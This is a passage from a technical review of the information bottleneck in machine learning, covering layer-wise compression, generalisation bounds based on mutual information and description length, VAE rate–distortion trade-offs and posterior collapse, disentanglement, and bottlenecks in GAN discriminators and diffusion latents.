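Estimating I(X;Z) in the large convolutional networks used in practice is still infeasible. *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi, 2026) instead tests how well a linear decoder can reconstruct a layer's own input from its output, in nine such networks trained on ImageNet. The researchers sampled small patches of each convolutional layer's input and measured the share of the patches' variance that the decoder recovered. This measure is closer to V-information, which counts only what a limited decoder can extract, than to mutual information.

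In seven of the nine networks, this share fell from nearly 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters span more than one position. Much of the loss comes from the architecture. Spiridonov and colleagues compared each trained layer with a randomly weighted layer of the same shape, both in these networks and in four more trained on CIFAR images. The trained weights preserved less than the random ones in 10 of the 13 networks, but the average difference was usually small, ranging from 10 percentage points less in AlexNet to 4 points more in a ResNet.

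Training also seems to have opposing effects on recovery. Giving a random layer the trained layer's pattern of inactive units reduced recovery in all 13 networks, while giving it the directions to which the trained weights respond increased recovery in 11. The study compares trained networks with random ones at a single point rather than following them through training, so it cannot show whether there is a compression phase. But it gives little support to the idea that learning consists mainly of discarding input detail.

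### What remains of the two-phase claim

The fitting phase is the best-supported part of the two-phase claim. An accurate classifier must have a large I(Z;Y), and most of the studies in Geiger's review report that it rises during training, though a poor estimator can hide the rise.

Gradient noise is not needed for the compression seen in the original experiment. In an updated version of their paper, Saxe and colleagues reproduced it with full-batch gradient descent, which uses all the training data at every step and so has no noise from differences between batches. The training method may still affect how much compression occurs, since Geiger cites one study in which stochastic gradient descent compressed the output layer more than another common optimiser.

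A compression phase is not universal either, since exact measurements in ReLU networks showed none in the hidden layers of the 12-bit network. Networks can still learn to ignore irrelevant input without one. Saxe and colleagues trained networks on inputs with relevant and irrelevant parts. The hidden layers lost information about the irrelevant part during fitting rather than afterwards, and their total information about the input could rise throughout training.

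## Does compression lead to better generalisation?

A network can lose information about its inputs without making fewer errors on new ones, so the benefit of compression needs its own proof. Such a proof usually gives a generalisation bound, a computable quantity that the generalisation gap does not exceed, with high probability over the draw of n training examples. When the loss is the error rate, the gap cannot exceed 1, so researchers call a bound above 1 vacuous.

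### Learning from a finite sample

The exact bottleneck method assumes that the joint distribution p(x,y) is known, but in practice its users estimate it from examples. Shamir, Sabato and Tishby (2010), in *Learning and generalization with the information bottleneck*, worked out how large the resulting errors can be. Suppose someone fixes an encoder with K codewords before seeing any data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the estimate of I(X;Z) is then wrong by at most

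(K ln n + ln K) × √(ln(4/δ) / 2n) + (K − 1)/n nats

The limit does not depend on the number of possible inputs. With ten codewords, 60,000 examples and 95% confidence, it is 0.68 nats. The matching limit for I(Z;Y) is 2.1 nats, which is almost useless for ten classes because the true value of I(Z;Y) is at most 2.3 nats.

If the same examples also determine the encoder, the guarantee has to cover every possible encoder at once. The error can then grow with √(K|X|/n), where |X| is the number of possible inputs. That is tolerable for text, where X might be a word from a vocabulary of 10,000, but |X| is far too large for images, since even a black-and-white picture of 28 by 28 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ possible values.

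Shamir and colleagues also proved a version in which the error in I(Z;Y) shrinks as I(X;Z) does, and they use this to justify I(X;Z) as a regulariser. However, Hafez-Kolahi, Kasaei and Soleymani-Baghshah (2019) point out in *Do Compressed Representations Generalize Better?* that one of the constants in this version is at least 1/p(x) for the rarest input x, and so at least |X|. The number of examples needed grows with the square of that constant. For the 12-bit task with 4,096 inputs, that means more than 16 million examples, enough to see every input thousands of times.

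These results concern errors in estimating information, not misclassification. Shamir and colleagues connect the two for document classification, where the classifier sees many words from the same topic. If the topics are equally far apart, a code that keeps half the relevant information needs documents about twice as long to reach the same limit on the error rate. They left a more general analysis to later work.

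### The conjectured bound

A simple counting argument suggests a much more direct link. Suppose the code has K equally likely values and there are two classes. A decoder is then a list of K answers, and there are 2ᴷ such lists. A standard result for finite sets of predictors limits the gap of all of them at once to about √(K/2n). A code that carries I(X;Z) bits has roughly 2^I(X;Z) likely values, which gives

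gap ≤ √[(2^I(X;Z) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n]

Kawaguchi, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?*, trace this conjecture to a 2019 paper by Shwartz-Ziv and others. If it were true, removing one bit from the representation would halve the number of examples needed.

Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues tested the idea for features fixed in advance, measuring compression by entropy. They confirmed that the number of examples can grow exponentially with the entropy, but the exponent also contains the tolerated error ε:

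n ≥ (2^(6H/ε) + ln(1/δ)) / ε²

Even with 1 bit of entropy and a tolerated gap of 10%, this is about 10²⁰ examples. The 1/ε is unavoidable, because entropy is an average, so a feature can have low entropy and still take a huge number of rare values. For example, a feature that takes one value 99% of the time and otherwise takes one of more than 10²⁷ equally likely values has an entropy of only 1 bit. Unless some rule connects the labels of the rare values, a learner has to see most of them to get its error rate below 0.1%.

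### An encoder that memorises

Even this weak guarantee fails when the encoder learns from the same data as the decoder. The counterexample of Hafez-Kolahi and colleagues is an encoder like the one that memorised the word in each training recording. It outputs the correct label for each training input, but its outputs for other inputs can be arbitrary.

Suppose two classes are equally common, and the encoder outputs the correct label, 0 or 1, for each training input and an arbitrary 0 or 1 for every other input. I(X;Z) is at most 1 bit, because the code has only two values. With 60,000 training examples, the conjectured bound limits the gap between training and test accuracy to 0.7 percentage points at 95% confidence. The real gap is 50 points, because the classifier is always right on the training set and no better than chance on new inputs.

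Further compression would not help, because the excess information is in the encoder's weights, not its output. The same example explains the large constants in the earlier theorems. If any encoder is allowed, generalisation is guaranteed only when the training data include nearly all possible inputs.

The counting argument may still be useful where training changes the features little. *Bounding generalization error with input compression* (2022) tested an input compression bound on infinitely wide networks, a mathematical idealisation in which features usually stay as they were at the start of training. The experiments measured how tight the bound was, how often it held and how well it ranked the networks, and the paper concludes that the bound is simple and effective.

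### A term for the code and a term for the encoder

Kawaguchi and colleagues proved bounds for both situations. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the gap for an encoder fixed independently of the training set is at most about

√[I(X;Z|Y) / n]

Unlike I(X;Z), the quantity I(X;Z|Y), which Fischer's conditional bottleneck also penalises, can fall to zero without loss of label information. The information is also no longer in an exponent, because the proof counts the likely codewords for each class, about 2^I(X;Z|Y), and the bound's main term depends on the logarithm of that number.

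In theory, the difference is very large. The table uses 1.28 million examples, the size of the ImageNet training set, and leaves out the term with δ. The last row uses the 45-bit rate of the best ImageNet VIB classifier as an upper limit on the information in its code.

| Information in the code, bits | Conjectured bound on the gap | Leading term of the fixed-encoder bound, before constants |
|---|---|---|
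| 10 | 0.02 | 0.002 |
| 20 | 0.64 | 0.003 |
| 45 | 3,700 | 0.005 |

The right-hand column is not a guarantee, because it omits factors that can be large. Suppose there are 2⁴⁵ equally likely images with arbitrary labels, and a fixed encoder gives each its own 45-bit code. A decoder can memorise the labels of 1.28 million codes and guess the rest, so the gap is about 0.5. For the theorem to hold, the omitted factors must contribute a factor of at least 100. The theorem describes what happens as n grows for a fixed distribution, and 1.28 million examples out of 35 trillion images is far too small a sample for that behaviour to appear. *Minimum Description Length and Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning* (Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski, 2023) raises a related problem with the learned-encoder theorem, reporting that its advertised scaling could not be derived from its full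 statement.

For a learned encoder, a second term enters. With S as the training set, the gap is at most about

√[(I(X;Z|Y) + I(encoder; S)) / n]

The two terms measure different ways a network can memorise. In the 45-bit example, the decoder memorised through a very detailed code, which makes I(X;Z|Y) large. The memorising encoder has a 1-bit code, so only I(encoder; S) can reflect its memorisation. If the labels are coin flips, the encoder's weights must record all n of them, so I(encoder; S) is at least n bits, or n ln 2 nats. The expression is then at least √(ln 2) ≈ 0.83, which is consistent with a gap of 0.5.

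The bound holds for every layer, so one can split the network into encoder and decoder at whichever layer makes the sum smallest. An early split leaves few trained weights in the encoder but a detailed code, while a late split leaves more weights in the encoder but a less detailed code. Pretraining the encoder on other data also helps. If a hospital freezes an encoder trained on public photographs and trains only a decoder on its own scans, I(encoder; S) is zero.

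I(X;Z|Y) is a property of one trained network, but I(encoder; S) depends on how the weights would vary over many possible training sets, so it can't be measured from a single run. The theorem doesn't guarantee that this second term is small. Kawaguchi and colleagues write that controlling the bottleneck is one way to control the generalisation gap, but "not the only or necessary way". A large upper bound doesn't show that the gap is large, so the theorem is compatible with ReLU networks that generalise well without compressing.

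### Do the two terms predict the gap?

Kawaguchi and colleagues trained 540 residual networks on subsets of 15,000 CIFAR-10 images, varying the architecture, weight decay, batch size, training subset and random seed. They added noise to the codes only for the measurement, and estimated I(encoder; S) by fitting a Gaussian distribution to the weights that training visits. The table shows how well several estimates predicted the gap in loss. Ordinary correlation measures a straight-line relationship, while rank correlation measures only whether an estimate puts the networks in the right order.

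| Estimate | Correlation with the gap | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Information in all the weights about the training set | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| I(X;Z\|Y), averaged over layers | 0.21 | 0.85 |
| I(X;Z\|Y), smallest value over layers | 0.71 | 0.70 |
| Sum of both terms, smallest value over layers | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The sum ranks the networks best, as expected from the theorem, but the average of I(X;Z|Y) alone does almost as well. In a smaller experiment, 216 networks sorted points in the plane into five classes while a constraint held the estimated I(X;Z) roughly constant. The correlation was 0.38 for I(X;Z|Y) and 0.41 for the sum.

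These correlations are encouraging, and much more consistent than the mixed ones measured in binary networks. But they may not be causal, because a setting such as weight decay could change both the generalisation gap and the estimate. The networks were also deterministic, so the estimates partly reflect how tightly the codes cluster at the chosen noise level.

### Description length instead of mutual information

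Sefidgaran, Zaidi and Krasnowski (2025) argue in *Generalization Guarantees for Representation Learning via Data-Dependent Gaussian Mixture Priors* that bounds based on mutual information are vacuous in most realistic settings, including when a deterministic encoder makes I(X;Z) infinite.

Kawaguchi and colleagues have a partial answer. They round the codes into cells, and their bound uses the information in the rounded codes, which is finite, plus twice the largest change in loss that the rounding can cause. Bigger cells reduce the information term but increase the loss term, so choosing convenient cells is not enough to get a better guarantee. Sefidgaran and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote to their 2023 paper that a similar repair works for mutual-information bounds as well as for their own.

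Their other objection is harder to address. Mutual information measures what the encoder keeps about one input at a time, so it doesn't capture how simple the encoder is. Suppose a classifier answers "yes" when a number between 0 and 1 exceeds a learned threshold near the middle. Its answer carries about 1 bit about each input, however many examples it has learned from. But if 2,000 inputs are sorted by size, the answers are a run of "no" followed by a run of "yes". Only 2,001 such patterns are possible, so 11 bits describe all 2,000 answers together. This joint description is short because the rule is simple, and simple rules generalise well.

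Sefidgaran and colleagues apply the same idea to codes. They take the n training examples and n new ones, and compare the encoder's output on all 2n with a reference distribution Q:

MDL(Q) = average KL[codes of all 2n examples ‖ Q]

MDL stands for minimum description length. Q may depend on the labels, but swapping the codes of two examples with the same label must not change the probability it assigns. Q therefore cannot treat training examples differently from new ones.

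The memorising encoder fails this requirement. An ideal encoder that always outputs the right label has a description length of zero, because Q can predict the label. With the memorising encoder, about a quarter of the examples in each class have the wrong code, all of them new. Q has no information about which ones they are, so it has to spread its probability over every possible arrangement of right and wrong codes, which makes the description length about 1.6 bits per training example.

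The 2023 bound on the average gap grows with √(MDL/n). The 2025 bound is much tighter when the training error is close to zero, where it is approximately

(MDL + ln n) / n

plus a small correction for chance differences between the label counts in the two sets. If MDL/n is 0.01, the older expression √(2 MDL/n) is 0.14 and the newer one is about 0.01. Both bounds hold for any decoder.

A deterministic encoder with continuous codes still has an infinite description length, so Sefidgaran and colleagues also prove a lossy version of their bound. It uses the description length of a slightly blurred encoder and adds the difference between the generalisation gaps of the original and blurred encoders. The decoder still receives the original codes. If the codes form tight clusters, heavy blurring shortens the description while changing few predictions, which would explain why geometric compression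 often accompanies good generalisation.

### A reference that learns the clusters

The bound suggests a penalty: keep the codes close to a reference that fits each class well. Sefidgaran and colleagues give every class its own mixture of 20 Gaussians, where Fischer's simplest conditional bottleneck has one Gaussian per class. For an input with label y, the basic form of the penalty is

−ln Σₘ αₘ exp(−KL[p(z|x) ‖ Qₘ])

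where Qₘ is the m-th Gaussian for class y and αₘ is its weight. Suppose a class has two Gaussians of equal weight, and a code's distribution is 1 nat from one and 10 nats from the other. The penalty is 1.69 nats, which is the distance to the nearer Gaussian plus ln 2. The code can stay in its own cluster without paying for its distance from the other.

For each training batch, the algorithm works out how much each Gaussian accounts for each code, moves the Gaussians a small step towards the codes they account for, and adds a little noise. The version in the experiments also blurs the codes before computing the penalty, and averages the formula above with a second estimate of the KL divergence.

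Sefidgaran and colleagues compared this with VIB and with their own 2023 method, which also uses several Gaussians per class. CNN4 is a small network with four convolutional layers, and ResNet18 is an 18-layer network already trained on ImageNet. USPS contains handwritten digits, and INTEL contains photographs of six kinds of scenery. The table gives test accuracy averaged over five runs.

| Network and dataset | No penalty | VIB | 2023 method | Gaussian mixture |
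|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN4, CIFAR-10 | 61.2% | 62.6% | 64.9% | 68.1% |
| CNN4, USPS | 94.8% | 95.2% | 95.5% | 96.3% |
| CNN4, INTEL | 75.6% | 75.9% | 76.3% | 77.6% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10 | 82.4% | 82.9% | 83.5% | 84.8% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-100 | 45.4% | 45.8% | 46.3% | 49.7% |

The mixture beats VIB in all five comparisons, by 1.1 to 5.5 points, while VIB beats the unpenalised network by only 0.3 to 1.4. The order of the four methods never changes, so chance is an unlikely explanation. But each figure is the best average test accuracy over the values of β tried, which favours all three penalties over the unpenalised network. The networks are also weak by current standards, and a gain of 5 points is easier to achieve at 63% accuracy than at 97%. The comparison omits the conditional entropy bottleneck and center loss, which also pull the representations of each class together.

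The experiments support the penalty more strongly than they support the theory. New examples are unavailable during training, so the penalty covers only the training half of the description length. The memorising encoder looks perfect on that half, because every code matches its label and the reference can fit the codes exactly. The noise and small steps are meant to partly offset this by keeping the reference from following the training data too closely. Fitting the reference to training codes also breaks the symmetry rule slightly. Sefidgaran and colleagues prove that small violations add only a small amount to the bound, but they leave the size of the violation in their own method to future work.

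## How does the bottleneck appear in generative models?

A generative model learns to produce new examples that resemble its training data. It has no label to predict, but the variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling introduced in 2013, has the same parts as a VIB classifier. Its encoder maps an image x to a Gaussian distribution over codes, and its decoder q(x|z) turns a code into a probability distribution over images. To make a new image, the model draws a code from the reference distribution r(z), usually a standard Gaussian, and decodes it. The training loss is

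loss = average of [−log q(x|z)] + average KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

This is the VIB loss with β = 1 and the input as its own target. The probability that the model gives to an image is the average of q(x|z) over all codes drawn from r(z), which is impractical to compute. On average, the loss is at least the negative logarithm of that probability, so the negative of the loss, called the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, is a lower bound on the model's log-likelihood. Higgins and colleagues' β-VAE multiplies the KL term by β, usually with a value above 1.

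The exact bottleneck objective gives no useful trade-off when the model must reconstruct its input. With Y = X, the quantity to maximize becomes (1 − β)I(X;Z), so any β below 1 favours copying the input and any β above 1 favours discarding it. Abdelaleem and colleagues explain that the two terms do not cancel in a real VAE because the compression term depends on the reference distribution and the prediction term on the decoder. The trade-off therefore comes from the limits of these two approximations.

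### Equal losses, different codes

In *Fixing a Broken ELBO*, Alemi, Poole and colleagues (2017) split the VAE loss into the rate R, defined as before, and the distortion D, the average of −log q(x|z), which measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the input. If H is the entropy of the data, then

H − D ≤ I(X;Z) ≤ R

Both inequalities are the VIB bounds with X in place of Y. Together they give R + D ≥ H, where R + D is the VAE loss. A perfect model reaches R + D = H, but it can do so in many ways. When R = 0 and D = H, the decoder ignores the code and produces the right distribution of images by itself. When R = H and D = 0, the code specifies each image exactly. The loss at β = 1 is the same at these two extremes and everywhere between them.

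A VAE can match the distribution of its data while its code carries almost no information about them. Alemi and colleagues showed this with data points that each came from a biased coin (70/30) plus noise, so that an observation carried 0.5 nats of information about the coin. A VAE with very flexible networks matched the data distribution almost perfectly, but its rate was only 0.0002 nats. They then trained the same networks to minimise distortion while holding the rate at 0.5 nats. The networks matched the data distribution just as well, and the codes now formed two clusters with about 70% and 30% of the probability, matching the coin. A practitioner would have to guess the right rate, which the researchers think is usually feasible.

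They also trained 12 architectures on MNIST. The table gives results for one of them at different values of β. Its decoder predicts each pixel from the code and the earlier pixels.

| β | Rate, nats | Distortion, nats | Sum, nats | Reconstruction of a digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 156 | 4.8 | 161 | almost exact |
| 0.15 | 120.3 | 8.1 | 128 | same digit, same handwriting |
| 1.0 | 6.2 | 74.1 | 80.3 | same digit, details vary |
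| 1.1 | 0.0004 | 80.6 | 80.6 | unrelated digit |

The sums for the last two models differ by only 0.3 nats, yet one model keeps the identity of the digit and the other keeps nothing. On a dataset of handwritten characters from many alphabets, 14 models had sums below 91.2 nats, with rates from 0.007 to 10.9.

As with the ImageNet classifier's 45 bits, much of the rate in the first row is mismatch between the codes and the reference. The lowest sum any model reached was 80.2 nats, so the data have at most 80.2 nats of entropy, and mismatch accounts for at least about 76 of the 156. This mismatch also explains why that model generated poor images. Its decoder had learned from the encoder's codes, but generation starts from codes drawn from r(z), which look different from the encoder's.

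### Posterior collapse

VAE researchers call the encoder's distribution the posterior and the reference the prior. Posterior collapse is the same failure as the collapse of VIB classifiers, and it can affect some or all coordinates of the code. In a linear model, one can derive exactly when collapse happens.

Suppose the data vary independently along several directions, the encoder and decoder are linear, and the decoder's output has Gaussian noise of fixed variance s². For a direction with variance v, a code with a rate of r nats leaves a squared error of at least v e^(−2r). The contribution of this direction to the loss is then, up to a constant,

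v e^(−2r) / (2s²) + βr

The slope with respect to r is zero when the remaining error equals βs², so the best rate is

r = ½ ln(v / (βs²)) if v > βs², and 0 otherwise

*Posterior Collapse of a Linear Latent Variable Model* (Wang and Ziyin, 2022) proves that the global optimum has this threshold. The table gives the rates for s² = 0.1.

| Variance v | Rate at β = 1, nats | Rate at β = 4, nats | β at which the direction collapses |
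|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.84 | 1.15 | 40 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 0.46 | 10 |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0 | 2 |

Raising β from 1 to 4 cuts the total rate from 3.34 to 1.61 nats and removes the weakest direction. The result depends on β and the decoder's noise variance s² only through their product, βs², so quadrupling s² would have the same effect. A value of β is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how noisy the decoder is.

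Many researchers had blamed collapse on the KL term and tried to weaken it. In *Don't Blame the ELBO!*, Lucas, Tucker and colleagues (2019) showed that the KL term is not the only cause. At β = 1, a linear VAE has the same best solution as probabilistic principal component analysis, an older method that maximises the exact likelihood without a KL term, and the VAE's loss adds no local optima. If the decoder's noise variance exceeds the data's variance along a direction, maximising the exact likelihood also drops that direction, because the model can treat the variation as noise. Lucas and colleagues also tried annealing the KL weight, but the codes typically collapsed again once it reached 1.

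They recommend learning s² along with the other weights. The best value is then the average variance of the directions that the code leaves out. In the example, a two-dimensional code leaves out the direction with variance 0.2, so s² becomes 0.2 and the other two directions get 1.50 and 0.80 nats at β = 1. Collapse can still occur if all directions have the same variance and the code has fewer dimensions than the data, because the learned noise then equals that variance and no direction exceeds the threshold.

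Wang and Ziyin add that partial collapse can be useful, since dropping weak directions removes noise. Their theory also worked beyond linear models, correctly predicting complete collapse at β ≈ 14 in a small regression task with a nonlinear network.

Collapse can also occur when the decoder is powerful enough to model the data alone, as in the MNIST table, because the model then loses nothing by ignoring the code. Alemi and colleagues remedy this by setting β below 1 or fixing a target rate.

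### Does a larger β separate the factors of variation?

A picture of a simple object depends on factors such as its position, size and orientation. A representation is disentangled if each factor has its own coordinate, so that changing one coordinate changes only one property of the picture. Higgins and colleagues proposed β-VAE because a β above 1 seemed to produce disentangled representations without any labels.

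Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, offered an explanation based on capacity. Each coordinate of the code is a noisy channel, and the KL term limits how much information the channels carry in total. Under a tight limit, the encoder keeps whatever reduces the reconstruction error most. For white shapes on a black background, this is position, because a shape drawn a few pixels off matches the original badly. As the limit loosens and position is encoded more precisely, further precision helps less, until information about size helps more. In the linear model, directions likewise switch on one after another as β falls.

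Burgess and colleagues argue that a new factor should get its own coordinate because different factors need different precision, and the encoder can adjust its noise only coordinate by coordinate. If two factors were mixed in one pair of coordinates, the encoder couldn't give each the right precision.

One experiment tested the order in which factors appear, using a model that received the true factors as input and added a learned amount of noise to each. During training, the limit on how much information the model could keep rose from 0.5 to 25 nats. Below 5 nats, the model kept only horizontal and vertical position, in equal shares. Its reconstructions showed the correct size at 7.3 nats, the correct shape at 15.4 and the correct rotation at 23.8. This supports the account of how capacity is divided, but it isn't evidence that a network can discover the factors, because the model received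 them already separated.

The equal shares also leave a gap in the argument. If horizontal and vertical position need the same precision, differences in precision can't explain why the encoder would prefer them to two diagonal axes. In the linear model, the VAE identifies individual directions only when their variances differ.

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that this problem is general. Suppose two independent factors have the same Gaussian distribution. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives two new variables that are also independent and Gaussian. A generator that first undoes the rotation produces the same images from the new variables as the original generator does from the old ones. Nobody can tell from the images alone which pair is the true one, and a code that separates one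 pair mixes the other. Their theorem constructs infinitely many such alternatives for any set of independent factors with a density, including uniform ones, for which a simple rotation does not work.

The theorem allows disentanglement to succeed when a method's built-in biases happen to suit the data. To see how often this happens, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models: six methods, including β-VAE, on seven datasets with six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds each. They scored the codes with six measures of disentanglement. On average, the choice of method explained 37% of the variance in the scores. Method and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Models with a good seed and a bad penalty strength often scored higher than models with a bad seed and a good penalty strength.

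Reconstruction error, the KL term and the other quantities available without labels were poor guides for picking out the good models. Settings chosen on one dataset beat a randomly chosen model on another dataset 59.3% of the time when the disentanglement measure stayed the same and 54.9% when it also changed, compared with 50% by chance. Higher disentanglement scores also did not reliably let a classifier learn from fewer examples. Locatello and colleagues fixed the six strengths for each method in advance, so some methods might do better with more tuning, but tuning needs the labels that these methods are supposed to avoid.

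A larger β can also shut down coordinates that the model needs. *A Multi-Level Causal Intervention Framework for Mechanistic Interpretability in Variational Autoencoders* (2025) finds that β-VAE separates factors by shutting down coordinates. With ten coordinates and five factors, a β of 4 shut down three to five coordinates, which left enough to represent the factors. With ten coordinates and ten face attributes, the model had no spare coordinates. FactorVAE, which instead penalises statistical dependence between coordinates, kept them in use.

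### Learning from two views

Locatello and colleagues suggested looking for extra signals, such as grouped examples, that show which factors matter. A second measurement of the same event is one such signal. Abdelaleem and colleagues built their multivariate framework around cases like this. A researcher draws one graph for how the codes arise from the data and another for what the codes should predict, and the framework gives the loss:

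minimise (information in the encoder graph) − β × (information in the decoder graph)

A larger β here means less compression, as in the original convention of Tishby and colleagues. Each term has a variational bound, and different graphs give different known methods.

| Method | Codes computed from | Codes must predict |
|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | X | X |
| VIB | X | Y |
| β-DVCCA | X | X and Y |
| Symmetric bottleneck | X and Y, one code each | X, Y and each other |

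In the symmetric bottleneck, X might be the activity of thousands of neurons and Y the angles of an animal's joints. One code then keeps the neural activity that relates to movement, and the other keeps the movement that relates to neural activity. The term that links the codes doesn't involve predicting raw data from either one, so the decoder bound does not apply, and the researchers use MINE to estimate the term. With noise-free encoders, the compression terms are nominally infinite and only the number of dimensions limits the codes. In this case, the framework connects to CLIP, which matches images with captions, and to Barlow Twins, which matches two distorted copies of an image.

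On noisy versions of MNIST and CIFAR-100, classifiers did best with codes from the symmetric bottleneck and β-DVCCA, whose graphs fit the structure of the data. The symmetric method also needed far fewer examples. The framework makes it easy to write a loss that suits a problem, but the researcher still has to know which graph is right.

### Limiting what a discriminator sees

A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks against each other. The generator makes images, and the discriminator tries to distinguish them from real ones. The generator improves by following the gradient of the discriminator's output. If the discriminator becomes nearly perfect, its output barely changes when an image changes slightly, so the gradient vanishes and the generator stops learning.

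Peng, Kanazawa and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Discriminator Bottleneck*, placed a VIB encoder inside the discriminator, which then classifies a noisy code instead of the image. They required the rate, averaged over equal numbers of real and generated images, to stay below a limit. Telling two equally common classes apart without error takes 1 bit, or 0.69 nats, so any smaller limit makes some mistakes unavoidable. With a limit of 0.5 nats, Fano's inequality implies that the discriminator misclassifies at least about 5% of sampled codes. The distributions of real and generated codes therefore have to overlap, which keeps the discriminator's gradient useful for training the generator.

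β adjusts itself during training by the rule described earlier for a fixed target rate. Peng and colleagues compared this with fixed values on an imitation task. A small fixed β gave the same performance as no bottleneck, and a large one sped up early learning but gave a worse final result. The adaptive version did best.

Adding the bottleneck to an existing GAN kept training stable on CIFAR-10 images, with only the information budget tuned. The plain GAN tended to diverge, as did one with ordinary noise added to the discriminator's inputs. The best result combined the bottleneck with a gradient penalty, which limits how steeply the discriminator's output can change. It reached a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 18.1. FID compares the statistics of generated and real images as represented by a trained network, and lower values are better. Combining the bottleneck with spectral normalisation,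 another stabiliser, tended to make training diverge.

In imitation learning, the discriminator classifies a movement as coming from a human recording or from the learner, and its output is the learner's reward. Peng and colleagues trained a simulated human body on a single recording of each skill. The table gives the average joint-angle error, in radians, over three runs.

| Reward | Backflip | Cartwheel | Dance | Run | Spinkick |
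|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain discriminator | 0.74 | 0.84 | 1.31 | 0.17 | 1.07 |
| With noise on its inputs | 0.42 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.21 | 0.95 |
| With a gradient penalty | 0.62 | 0.69 | 0.80 | 0.12 | 0.64 |
| With a bottleneck | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.34 |
| With a bottleneck and a gradient penalty | 0.46 | 0.31 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.31 |
| Designed by hand | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.19 |

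The bottleneck roughly halves the error on the cartwheel, dance and spinkick compared with the best alternative discriminator. It makes no difference on running, and its lead over added noise on the backflip is within the variation between runs. When the demonstration was a video of a simulated runner instead of a recording of joint angles, only the learner with the bottleneck learned to run.

Peng and colleagues used mazes to try to separate the effect of the information limit from the effect of the noise added with it. They learned a reward in one maze and used it to train a new agent in the mirror image. In the harder maze, the agent scored 74 with the limit and 62 without it, but the standard deviations were above 30, so most of the improvement may come from the added noise. The limit made a clearer difference in the easier maze.

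### How many bits should a diffusion model's codes carry?

A diffusion model generates an image by starting from random noise and removing it in small steps. Doing this on every pixel of a large image takes a lot of computation, so many systems, including Stable Diffusion, run the process on an autoencoder's codes, called latents, and then decode the result. The latents must hold enough detail for the decoder to rebuild the image, but the more they hold, the harder it is for the diffusion model to learn their distribution.

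The usual solution is a VAE with a tiny weight on the KL term. *SpeeDiff* (2026) reports that this weight strongly affects the generated images. A weight of zero gave good reconstructions but worse generated images, and a large weight damaged both. The best value was 0.00001, at which the encoder's noise had a typical standard deviation of about 0.03, compared with 1 for the reference distribution. Because these decoders train on a mixture of losses that is not a log-probability, the weight has no fixed meaning, and a small value can still impose a real penalty.

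A diffusion model can produce worse images when trained in a poorly chosen latent space than when trained directly on pixels. In *Understanding Latent Diffusability via Fisher Geometry* (2026), a diffusion model trained on the pixels of 64 × 64 face images reached an FID of 2.56. The same approach reached 62.51 on the codes of a standard VAE and 14.97 on those of an autoencoder with a weak KL penalty. For the weakly penalised autoencoder, the FID fell to 3.58 when the generated images were compared with its own reconstructions instead of the original photographs, so most of the loss in quality came from the autoencoder and not from the difficulty of modelling its codes.

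*Unified Latents (UL)* (Heek, Hoogeboom and colleagues, 2026) replaces the Gaussian reference with a diffusion model trained together with the encoder. The encoder outputs a single point and adds noise with a fixed standard deviation of about 0.08. Because the reference can adapt to the codes, the rate should be a tight bound on the information they carry. The decoder is also a diffusion model, and its loss gets extra weight, which is equivalent to setting β below 1. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train a larger diffusion model on the codes to generate images. The table gives their results on 512 × 512 ImageNet images for two sizes of this final model.

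| Equivalent β | Bits per pixel | FID of reconstructions | FID of generated images, small model | FID of generated images, medium model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.77 | 0.035 | 0.79 | 1.42 | 1.37 |
| 0.67 | 0.059 | 0.47 | 1.54 | 1.31 |
| 0.59 | 0.083 | 0.36 | 1.77 | 1.38 |
| 0.53 | 0.101 | 0.31 | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| 0.48 | 0.116 | 0.27 | 2.38 | 1.58 |

Extra bits always improve reconstructions, but they don't always improve generated images. The small model does best with the most compressed codes, about 9,000 bits per image. The medium model does best at about 15,000 bits, though its first three results are so close that the exact optimum is uncertain. The best amount of information thus depends on the model that learns the codes, and Heek and colleagues suggest working out how it grows with the training budget.

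The comparison with a Gaussian reference shows how much the mismatch matters. For reconstructions of similar quality, codes trained with a Gaussian reference took 0.39 bits per pixel when measured against the Gaussian and 0.26 when measured with a diffusion model trained on them afterwards. Codes trained with a diffusion reference took 0.079. The FID of the generated images was 2.5 with the Gaussian reference and 1.4 with the diffusion reference.

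The method also worked on video. On Kinetics-600, a set of short clips, the medium model reached 1.3 on the video version of FID, a record at the time, and the small one reached 1.7. But at low bit rates, fine details such as small text disappear and the decoder generates substitutes. A diffusion decoder also takes about ten times as much computation to run as the usual kind, and Heek and colleagues leave out the autoencoder when they compare training computation.

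The reconstruction loss also affects the rate. Most image autoencoders add a perceptual loss, which compares the features that a trained network extracts from two images, or an adversarial loss from a discriminator. Strano, Cerovaz and colleagues (2026), in *How Neural Losses Shape VAE Latents*, prove that, once the scales match, such losses never require a higher ideal rate than squared pixel error. Images with nearly equal pixels also have nearly equal features, but the reverse need not hold, so the code can omit pixel differences that barely change the features. The theorem concerns ideal codes, so they also trained VAEs on photographs of faces and everyday objects. At every β, the rate fell steadily as the perceptual or adversarial share of the loss grew.

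With the rate held fixed by adjusting β during training, autoencoders trained on pixel error put most of the information in a few coordinates, as in the linear model, where the directions with the most variance get the highest rates. Perceptual or adversarial losses spread the information more evenly. Two autoencoders with the same number of bits can therefore give a diffusion model quite different codes to learn. *Improving the Diffusability of Autoencoders* (2025) also finds that the KL penalty strengthens rapid variation between neighbouring positions in the latents, which makes them harder for a diffusion model to learn.

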